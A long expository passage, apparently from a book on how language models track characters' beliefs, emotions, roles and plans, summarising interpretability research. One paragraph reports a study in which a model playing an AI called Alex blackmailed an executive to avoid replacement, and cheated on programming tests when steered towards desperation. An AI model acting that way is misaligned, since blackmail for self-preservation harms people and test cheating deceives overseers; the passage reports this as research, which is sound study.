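A model may fail on the transparent bag because it doesn't understand what "transparent" implies, as Kosinski suggested, rather than because it can't reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say which of the two she loves eating.

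| Wording | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ... and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| ... and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| ... and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, but saying that Anna recognized the contents made a large one. The two similar sentences above it had smaller effects, so the gain did not come just from adding words or mentioning her thoughts. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a clear container will recognize what is in it.

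The last version nearly states the belief the question is about, so it shows that GPT-4 could use what a character knew when the story stated it. Even on this version, GPT-3.5 reached only 54%. Fiction seldom states a character's knowledge so directly. A novelist writes that a wife sees the second wine glass on the table and lets the reader infer what she now believes.

### Stories with no familiar plot

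By 2023, the Sally and Anne story had appeared in so many papers and textbooks that it was almost certainly in models' training data. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that GPT-4 matched or beat people on false-belief tests in a comparison with 1,907 participants, but was worse at spotting when a character had said something tactless. The false-belief result may partly reflect how familiar this kind of test has become.

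*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) avoided the familiar plot by using StorySim, a program that generates stories from random movements. Characters enter and leave rooms, and anyone in a room sees where the others go when they leave it. A model might be asked where Bob thinks Alice is. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on the classic Sally and Anne story. On random stories of the same length (five events), GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

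They also wrote pairs of questions with the same answer. The belief question asked where character A thinks character B thinks character C is. The factual question asked where C went when all three were last together, which requires following events but not beliefs. In stories of 100 events, every model did worse on the belief question, including GPT-5.4, which they tested in March 2026. GPT-5.4 got 81 of 100 factual questions right, but its score on belief questions was within nine points of GPT-4's, despite two years of development between them. OpenAI has released newer models since.

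These stories require readers to keep track of more than most novels do. A reader can enjoy a farce, for example, without remembering a hundred entrances and exits. But people can do the task, since twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim questions about one character's belief.

GPT-3 had mostly erred by choosing the latest place, but these models erred mostly in other ways. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked enough information, and R1 sometimes ran out of space while retracing the story. When the models named a wrong room, they most often chose the first one where the two characters had met. In a separate set of tasks, every model did worst at inferring a goal, such as working out from the movements which person Bob was trying to follow.

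### Following objects through a series of changes

Keeping track of characters' beliefs depends on keeping track of objects. In 2023, Kim and Schuster designed a test of object tracking that involves no characters. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes and reuses it. Each prompt gives the contents of seven boxes, then up to twelve operations that change those contents, and the model has to state what each box contains at the end.

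Suppose box 1 holds a key, box 2 holds a lamp and box 3 is empty. Someone moves the contents of box 1 to box 3, then puts a coin in box 1. A model that copies from the opening description will get boxes 1 and 3 wrong but box 2 right. The researchers therefore score boxes that no operation has touched separately from those that have changed.

Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and other models, and only those with additional training on code tracked the boxes reliably, according to *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024). Code may help because programs often give variables new values, and predicting the next line often requires knowing their current values. GPT-3's 2020 training mix had no separate source of code. These results fit what early users saw, such as stories by the 2020 model in which an object or a wish disappeared from one paragraph to the next, but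 the boxes test cannot show that the two failures have the same cause.

### What a right answer leaves open

Trott and colleagues describe three ways to interpret a model that passes a false-belief test. The first is to credit it with reasoning about beliefs, as psychologists do with infants and apes that pass. The second is to hold that a language model cannot reason about beliefs, perhaps because it has no body or social life, so its success shows that the test is faulty. The third, which Ullman defends, is that the test can be valid for people but not for machines, because the two may reach the same answer by different methods.

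Research on animals faces the same difficulty. A chimpanzee that takes food only when a rival can't see it may understand what the rival sees, or may have learned to respond to the direction of the rival's head. Trott and colleagues favour a solution from that field, varying the situation widely. If an animal responds the same way to closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, it has grouped things that have little in common except that they prevent seeing. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues similarly ask for tests that rule out alternatives such as learned associations.

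More varied tests can rule out individual shortcuts, but a model could still pass with a long enough list of cues, such as windows, phone calls and glass jars. Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it keeps a single record of who knows what.

### Reading activations and changing them

To detect Odile's belief about the letter with a probe, researchers could collect the activation vector $h$ from many similar stories and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

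$$P(\text{she believes the original place}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

is high for the stories in which she missed the move and low for the others. If the probe then works on new stories, the information is in the activations.

However, the network may not use the information this probe detects. Like the probe that responded only to the word "cellar", this one could be responding only to Odile's absence, even if the network never uses it to predict where she will look.

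To test this, a researcher could change the activations to indicate that Odile saw the move, then check whether the model's answer changes from the desk to the clock case. An arbitrary change might just disrupt the network, so many researchers copy activations from the same model's run on another story.

According to *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), Li, Nye and Andreas showed in 2021 that language models' activations encode the changing states of the things a text describes, and that linear probes can be used to find and alter these states. This is evidence against the view that a model stores only links between phrases. The paper also cites 2024 work by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, who could read different characters' beliefs from a model's activations and substantially changed its performance on belief questions by intervening on those activations.

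A record of this kind also has to attach each fact to the right person. If a story mentions Nell, Tom, milk and tea, a network that registered only those four words could not represent who had the tea. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that models solve this problem with what they called binding IDs. The model adds matching tags to the activations for a name and its attribute, so it can later use the tag to find the attribute. In 2024, Dai and colleagues identified a related tag, the ordering ID, which marks whether something came first or second in the text.

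### Tracing a belief through Llama 3

Prakash and colleagues used these ordering labels to explain, from start to finish, how a model answers a question about a belief. They wrote template stories with two characters, two containers and two contents, and studied mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 80 layers. The invented story below follows their template:

> Nell and Tom are working in a kitchen. Nell fills an opaque jug with milk. Then Tom fills an opaque flask with tea. What does Tom believe the flask contains?

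The prompt also states that characters have beliefs only about what they do or see, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The right answer here is "tea", but it would be "unknown" if the question were about Tom and the jug.

The researchers call the basic operation a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits next to some information at an earlier token. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token that may need the information. An attention head at the later token $t$ gives an earlier token $s$ a weight that depends on how well the two match:

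$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The head computes $q_t$ from the pointer and $k_s$ from the address, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. A good match gives a large weight, and the head brings the stored information forward. An induction head, by contrast, relies on a repeated token and needs no second copy of a label. Llama 3 uses two lookbacks to answer the question about Tom:

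1. **Labelling.** The model marks Nell as the first character and Tom as the second, the jug as the first container and the flask as the second, and milk as the first content and tea as the second.
2. **Binding.** It copies the labels for Nell and the jug to the word "milk", and those for Tom and the flask to the word "tea". The activations at "tea" now include the address "second character, second container" and the label "second content".
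3. **Reading the question.** The question names Tom and the flask, so the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt as a pointer.
4. **Binding lookback.** The pointer matches the address at "tea". The model retrieves the label "second content", but not yet the word.
5. **Answer lookback.** That label becomes a new pointer, which also matches the activations at "tea". This time the model retrieves the word itself and outputs "tea".

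Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model carries labels, rather than just the word "tea", because it processes the story before the question. While processing the story, it has no information about which fact it will need. Storing each fact under a label lets it answer many possible questions later.

For a question about Tom and the jug, the pointer would be "second character, first container". Neither of the contents has that address, which is consistent with the answer "unknown".

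### Swapping activations between two stories

The evidence for these steps comes from experiments in which the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, copied some activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. They used 80 pairs in each experiment and tested every layer.

In the most revealing experiment, the second story reverses the order of the two characters and changes the drinks. Tom fills the flask with cocoa, and then Nell fills the jug with water. The question is still about Tom and the flask, so the right answer is "cocoa", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at this prompt's last token into the run on the original story, where the right answer is "tea".

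If those activations contain the word "cocoa", the model should now answer "cocoa". If they contain only the label "first content", it should look up the first content in the original story and answer "milk", which is a wrong answer to the original question and doesn't appear in the second story. The model consistently answered "milk" when the copied activations came from layers 34 to 52. When they came from layers after 56, it gave the second story's answer in all 80 cases. The model apparently replaced the label with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

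The other swaps tested the earlier steps. In this table, the original answer is always "tea".

| Activations copied into the original run | Predicted answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the activations at the drinks held fixed | Milk | 20–34 |
| The two drinks, from a story with the same two sentences in reverse order | Milk | 33–38 |
| Last token, when it contains a label | Milk | 34–52 |
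| Last token, when it contains a word | Cocoa | After 56 |

When the researchers ran the first experiment without holding the drinks' activations fixed, the swap largely failed to change the answer. Their account predicts this, because the altered labels then reach both the address and the pointer, so the two still match.

Copying all the activations at a token might also move information unrelated to labels, so the researchers searched for the smallest useful set of directions in the activations and swapped only those. In the experiments on the last token, this worked as well as swapping all the activations.

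The swaps are much stronger evidence than a correct answer. A store of links between phrases might produce "tea", but it is hard to see why it would switch to "milk" after receiving activations from a story about cocoa and water. The result also supports a prediction of Andreas's theory, that altering a model's record of a character should change the later text.

In these cases, the model looks up a record of who put what where. The same two lookbacks could presumably also answer the factual question "What did Tom put in the flask?", so they do not by themselves show that the model represents Tom's belief as a belief.

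### When one character can see another

The third lookback relates more directly to what a character knows. Prakash and colleagues added sentences such as "Nell can observe Tom's actions. Tom cannot observe Nell's actions." Nell now knows that the flask contains tea, although she did not fill it. A model that stored only each character's own actions would answer "unknown" when asked what she believes the flask contains.

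According to the researchers, the model gives the sentence about who can see whom a separate label, called a visibility ID. One copy of the label stays with that sentence and another goes to the tokens that follow. When the model processes the question, it matches the two copies and retrieves information that adds what Tom knows to what Nell knows.

To test this, they took a story in which a character could not see the other's actions and copied in activations from a version in which the character could. They predicted that the answer would change from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing only the activations for the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, neither worked alone, presumably because one copy of the label had changed and the other had not. Replacing both worked from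 layer 10 onwards, as expected if the model matches the two copies between layers 24 and 31.

In this step, the model may retrieve the ordering label of the character being watched, in this case Tom. The results suggested this when the researchers blocked attention to earlier sentences, but they describe it as speculation because stories with only two characters can't settle it.

### How far the explanation reaches

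No character in these template stories holds a false belief. Tom either knows what is in a container or has no idea, whereas Odile is sure of something untrue. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism when they tested the model on BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. In one pair of stories, swapping the label at the last token changed the answer from almond milk to oat milk, at nearly the same layers as in the template stories. But they could not run all the experiments on BigToM, and the labels lay along different directions in the activations than before. The model may therefore use the same procedure on both kinds of story without recording beliefs in a single place.

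Nothing in the template stories changes once a character has acted, either. By contrast, Odile's letter moves, and the model has to remember that Odile thinks it is in the old place and Piet thinks it is in the new one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that earlier work on full-size models had explained how they bind facts that stay fixed, but not how they follow changes.

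The mechanism also appears in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which responded to the swaps in the same way. With three characters, three containers and three contents, all three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else, and Qwen still used the binding and answer lookbacks. None of them could answer consistently once the story specified who could see whom. A scene with six characters and a secret would be well beyond what this research has explained.

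The researchers ran the swaps only on questions that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain its successes and not its mistakes. They also used only post-trained models. They did give the questions to some base models, with these results:

| Model | Nobody can see: base | Nobody can see: post-trained | Seeing specified: base | Seeing specified: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
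| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.0% | 94.8% | 6.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86.5% | 96.2% | 43.3% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 29.7% | 34.9% | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 44.6% | 72.2% | 29.3% | 31.0% |

Post-training usually helped, sometimes enormously. But the prompt begins with six numbered instructions, and base models are bad at following instructions, so their low scores may be poor evidence of what they keep track of. The 14-billion-parameter base model got 86.5% of the simpler questions right, so it must have some way of finding the right drink. In an earlier paper on entity tracking, some of the same researchers concluded that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms a model already has, so base models plausibly use lookbacks too. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so outsiders could not run these swaps on it even when its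 public service was open.

Answering a question is also easier than writing a scene because the question names a character and a container, which gives the model both parts of the pointer. An unfinished sentence such as "Nell picked up the flask, expecting" also names both, so the same lookbacks might help the model complete it. But a model writing a story first has to bring Nell to the flask and recognize that her mistake about what is inside could matter to the plot, without a question to prompt it.

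## How models represent a character's emotions, traits and voice

Writers usually state where a letter is, but they often leave readers to infer that a character is jealous or ashamed. The inference is useful because one emotion makes many different acts likely. If Odile Renn is furious with her nephew, she may slam a door, refuse his help or stop speaking, and a model with a single representation of her anger could use it to raise the probability of all three. Researchers have looked for such representations in recent models, as well as representations of traits and of events that a story has not yet reached.

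### Finding a direction for an emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. This produced about 205,000 stories in total. They then ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

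If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the direction for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171} \sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{h}_k$$

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short and having a main character. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. The reading for "afraid" at any token then measures how strongly the activations there point in the "afraid" direction.

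When the researchers ran the model on a large collection of documents other than the stories it had written, the passages with the highest readings for each direction illustrated the right emotion. This suggests that the directions captured more than habits of the model's own prose. The direction for "sad" also raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the one for "desperate" raised those of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

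Another test changed the meaning of a message but almost none of its wording. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The reading for "terrified" in the later layers was higher when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the reading reflected the danger rather than the speaker's mood. Fiction depends on the same difference when a character happily drinks from a glass that the reader knows is poisoned.

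The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what the model writes by steering it, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In one scenario, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played an AI called Alex, who learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, Alex blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail substantially more common, and adding "calm" made it much rarer. Adding "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tests, even in a case where the text showed no sign of emotion.

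These results are hard to explain if the model has only separate links between phrases, because one change to the activations affected very different acts in the way desperation would affect a person. But both acts belonged to an AI character, and the researchers did not report a similar test on an invented person such as Renn. They also stress that the directions do not imply that the model feels anything.

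### Moods that come and go

The readings mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words and do not stay high for as long as a character is supposed to be sad or angry. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred to the calm person, the reading for "calm" rose in the later layers and the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had connected each emotion with the right person, but the reading for that emotion rose again only when the text returned to that person.

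Earlier context still has some effect in between. In another test, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers responded to the party almost identically in both versions. In the later layers, the reading for "happy" still differed between the versions, and the difference grew again just before the model's reply.

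The researchers then tested whether the model represents a character's emotion throughout that character's lines. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions, and trained a probe to identify the emotion from the model's activations during that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| How the character speaks | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
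| Hides it | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The probe worked even when the character hid the emotion, but its readings on ordinary documents were very weak, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They did find a separate representation of a character who holds back an expected emotion, such as someone who stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally anger them.

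A transformer may not need a standing record of a character's emotions, because its attention heads can retrieve information from earlier tokens that are still in the context window. If Nell was frightened in the cellar on page one, information about her fear can stay with the words that described it. When her name appears on page three, a head can match it to those words and retrieve that information, much as lookbacks retrieve the contents of a flask. An LSTM's running state, by contrast, has to carry anything the model will need later.

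Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not trace the attention heads that would be involved. If they are right, a probe that finds no fear while Nell is buttering toast does not show that the model has lost the information that she is afraid.

### Directions for the present speaker and the other one

In a conversation, a model has to track two speakers' emotions separately. To find out how, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, randomly assigned each an emotion, and extracted directions separately for each speaker's turns. The directions for the human's emotion during the human's turns closely matched those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. The model therefore used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's.

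The two sets were nearly orthogonal, or at right angles, so a change along one barely affects the reading along the other. Suppose Piet has sold the boat that Odile wanted, and is delighted with the price. She is furious. The finding predicts these readings as they argue:

| Who is speaking | Present-speaker directions | Other-speaker directions |
|---|---|---|
| Piet | Delight | Anger |
| Odile | Anger | Delight |

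The readings swap whenever the speaker changes. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", or presenting the dialogue as a story, produced very similar directions, so the directions were not specific to the AI assistant. The other-speaker directions also seemed to include how the present speaker might react. During Odile's lines, for example, they might reflect both Piet's delight and Odile's likely response to it.

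This fits the simulator view, which predicts that a model uses the same machinery for opposed characters. But the dialogues had only two speakers. To write a family argument among five people, a model would need some way to tell four "others" apart. It could do this by attending to each person's earlier lines, but this experiment did not test that.

### Following a story sentence by sentence

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed the mood of whole stories in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used short machine-written stories, 2,500 for training and 500 for testing. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was so far. They converted the answer to a score between 0 and 1 by weighting each rating by its probability:

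$$y = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=0}^{10} i \cdot P(\text{rating} = i)$$

In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and rescues them. The happiness score drops when the hero falls, the sadness score rises when the hero finds the creatures, and both changes reverse at the rescue.

Separately, they ran the model on the story alone, with no questions, and recorded its activations at the end of each sentence. Simple probes on these activations predicted the emotion scores with a typical error of 0.09, or about one point on the ten-point scale. The activations therefore contained this information even without a question about it. A model processes its own writing the same way as text from a user, so similar information should be available while it writes a story.

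Emotions that people rate as similar in pleasantness and intensity were also close together in the model's scores, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of distances. Steering towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. Probes did nearly as well on an arbitrary set of concepts, with an error of 0.11, so an accurate probe alone would be weak evidence that emotions have a special place in the network. The steering results and how the emotions were arranged are stronger evidence.

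*Meandering on Manifolds*, Goodfire's account of its own study, illustrates the use of such tracking with the missing word in "No, I am your ___" from *The Empire Strikes Back*. A model could have memorised that line, but not a similar revelation in a new script.

The main limitation for characters is that each score describes the whole story. If a thief is overjoyed and the victim is in despair, the model gives a single rating for happiness. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to extend the method to individual characters.

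### When a probe for truth changes sides

If a model's activations depend on who is speaking, a probe may not reveal what the model itself "believes". In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3, a post-trained Google model with 27 billion parameters. They paired each yes-or-no question with both answers and trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones, using the model's activations at the answer.

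A simple version of the probe failed when a user declared it "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every true answer. After a few exchanges, the probe classified false answers as true and true ones as false. It may have learned to detect the expected answer, which is usually the true one. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training so it would recognise true answers both in ordinary conversations and on opposite day.

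They then placed earlier conversations in the prompt as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The improved probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way.

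| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| General facts, chakra conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra results are the clearer case, because which answers about an AI's consciousness are true is debatable. The reversals also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. They were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

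In another test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the reversals reflect the role the model is playing, because a lasting change in its knowledge would not reverse with every change of speaker.

Text clearly labelled as fiction had much less effect. The researchers had a user request a science-fiction story, put the story in the model's reply, and then asked questions. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings. One about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. Writing about a character therefore seems to affect the model differently from having spoken as one.

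But the questions came after the story, when the model was speaking as an assistant again, so the test does not show what the probe would read while the model was speaking as a character. The argument between the two copies is closer to that situation, and the readings did follow the speaker there.

Steering was also unreliable. The same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. The interventions were applied before the model answered, while the probe read activations at the answer, so they do not show that the probe's directions caused the answers.

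A researcher who wants to read a model's own view from its activations therefore needs to know what role the model was playing. If Odile Renn insists that batteries poison the air and a probe classifies the claim as true, the reading may mean only that the claim is true according to Renn. With an assistant, researchers can at least compare the reading with one taken in an empty conversation. A base model has no usual speaker to compare with, so it is unclear what would count as its own view.

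### Traits, roles and ways of speaking

Traits such as malice or curtness last longer than moods. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that directions in a model's activations, which they called persona vectors, correspond to traits including "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that adding one of these directions produced the matching behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training could move the activations along the same directions. The "evil" direction broke down into narrower parts, such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

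This suggests how a prompt could create a fictional character. Sample lines might move the model's activations towards existing directions for curtness and suspicion, even if the model has nothing stored under the name "Odile Renn".

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole roles in post-trained versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultants and teenagers to ghosts and swarms. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. They then averaged the activations for each role over the answers in which the model took on that role.

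Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The most important one was very similar in all three models. It had bards, ghosts and other fanciful figures at one end, and reviewers, consultants and the models' usual assistant character near the other. The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activations for the usual assistant minus the average for all the other roles.

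Steering away from the assistant end made the models play roles more fully. When Qwen was instructed to act as a debugger and a user asked for its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it invented a life history and became Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering made it a coder who prays to the god of the code. Gemma and Llama also took on a mystical, poetic voice when steered far enough.

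In long conversations, a model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its earlier position. Practical questions kept it near the assistant end, while emotional confessions and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. Traits, like moods, may therefore need recent text to sustain them, which would help explain why sample lines in a prompt work so well.

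A small set of directions can describe a type of person better than it can describe an individual. Two curt clock repairers would have similar positions along these directions even if only one had a father who lost a boat at cards. The model would have to get that detail from the text. The directions are also a rough guide to voice. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits, including "flippant" and "sarcastic", but sarcasm doesn't determine how long a person's sentences are or whether they use slang.

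### Planning a rhyme and planning a plot

A character with an aim is more convincing if earlier scenes prepare for later ones, but GPT-3's training rewarded only predicting the next token. The best evidence that a model can still prepare for a later word comes from rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, completed a couplet. The researchers supplied a first line in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to "a starving rabbit".

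Researchers broke the model's activations into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a word or topic. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Inserting "green" after a first line about the silver moon produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, steering affected the rhyme only when applied at the line break. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

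*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to write earlier text that makes the word fit. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should make the model choose "an" instead of "a". Among the Qwen 3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped smaller models choose the correct article.

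The larger of these models completed couplets with a correct rhyme more than half the time and often identified the rhyme early, but even they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to that rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that probes at the line break recover more information about the coming rhyme in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some evidence of planning even in its smallest models, and more in those with post-training.

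Planning a plot would require looking much further ahead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four post-trained models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another model identified 23,355 important events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind or feelings, a relationship, or the outside world. The researchers then trained probes to predict the type of later events from the activations at the end of each event.

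For at least the next four events, the probes did better than a fixed guess based on how common each type was. But the text also contains clues. If two sisters have just discovered that they are engaged to the same man, a reader could predict a change in a relationship. So Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far, produced by a separate model. Predictions from the activations were clearly better than these only for the next event. Beyond that, the probes may have picked up only what the story already made likely.

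They also steered one model, OLMo, along the direction that predicted a change in a relationship. At the second-highest strength, the share of such events in a story rose by 17 percentage points when they steered one way and fell by 24 when they steered the other way. In Gemma, strong steering either way reduced the share and made much of the text incoherent. Because the steering continued throughout each story, it changed the general mix of events and did not reveal a plan for any particular event.

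To meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions in a murder mystery, researchers would have to find a representation of the culprit in an early chapter, replace it with another suspect, and check that both the confession and the clues before it changed to match. None of these studies did this. Probes that predict the next kind of event are also consistent with *ANIMASK*, where models continued stories for many scenes but rarely ended them.

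### What these results suggest about GPT-3

Nearly all of this evidence comes from post-trained models released years after GPT-3. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so the best available comparison is with newer base models.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied their emotion directions to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took readings just before the assistant's reply. The readings correlated with those from the post-trained model at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for emotions such as "playful" and "spiteful". It therefore seems to have changed how strongly the model used the directions more than it created them. However, the researchers assumed each direction meant the same thing in both models and measured only the assistant's replies, so the result does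 not show that post-training made fictional characters gloomier.

Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 the role-playing answers that the post-trained version had written. The main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in both versions, though this may be partly because both were processing the same text. In a more independent test, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 along the assistant axis and had them complete "My job is to". Even without post-training, steering changed what sort of person the models wrote about. They more often described supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

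Marks and colleagues cite further evidence that post-training reuses what a model learned from predicting text. Tools that break a base model's activations into features usually still work after post-training. In GPT-4o, a feature that controlled malicious behaviour after further training also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. But Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

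When a user asked a newer base model, the one behind Sonnet 4.5, about being retired, it described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic". Its training text presumably included material about AI assistants that did not exist in 2020, so it may have learned some of the assistant character from text alone, in a way GPT-3 could not have.

The best-supported inference is that predicting text can produce general directions for emotions and types of people, without any reward for playing a character. GPT-3 learned to predict text from novels, interviews and arguments, so it probably had some version of these directions. Nobody can say how precise they were or how much they affected its stories. GPT-3 may also have had separate emotion directions for the present speaker and other speakers, since those in Sonnet 4.5 did not depend on the assistant character. The evidence for these is less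 direct, because the comparison with the base model used only the original emotion directions.

The evidence that GPT-3 planned its rhymes is weaker still. GPT-3 was larger than any of the open models in the rhyme studies, but it was trained on much less text and without the post-training that seems to strengthen planning. When a GPT-3 couplet rhymes, the model could have planned the rhyme at the line break or found it by luck at the last word.

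Researchers could learn more from a stand-in for GPT-3, an open-weights base model trained only on text from before 2020. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the emotion method to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, so the method can be used outside Anthropic. The stand-in would have to be able to write stories similar to GPT-3's, so that researchers could steer a character's anger or fear and see whether the character's later actions changed.
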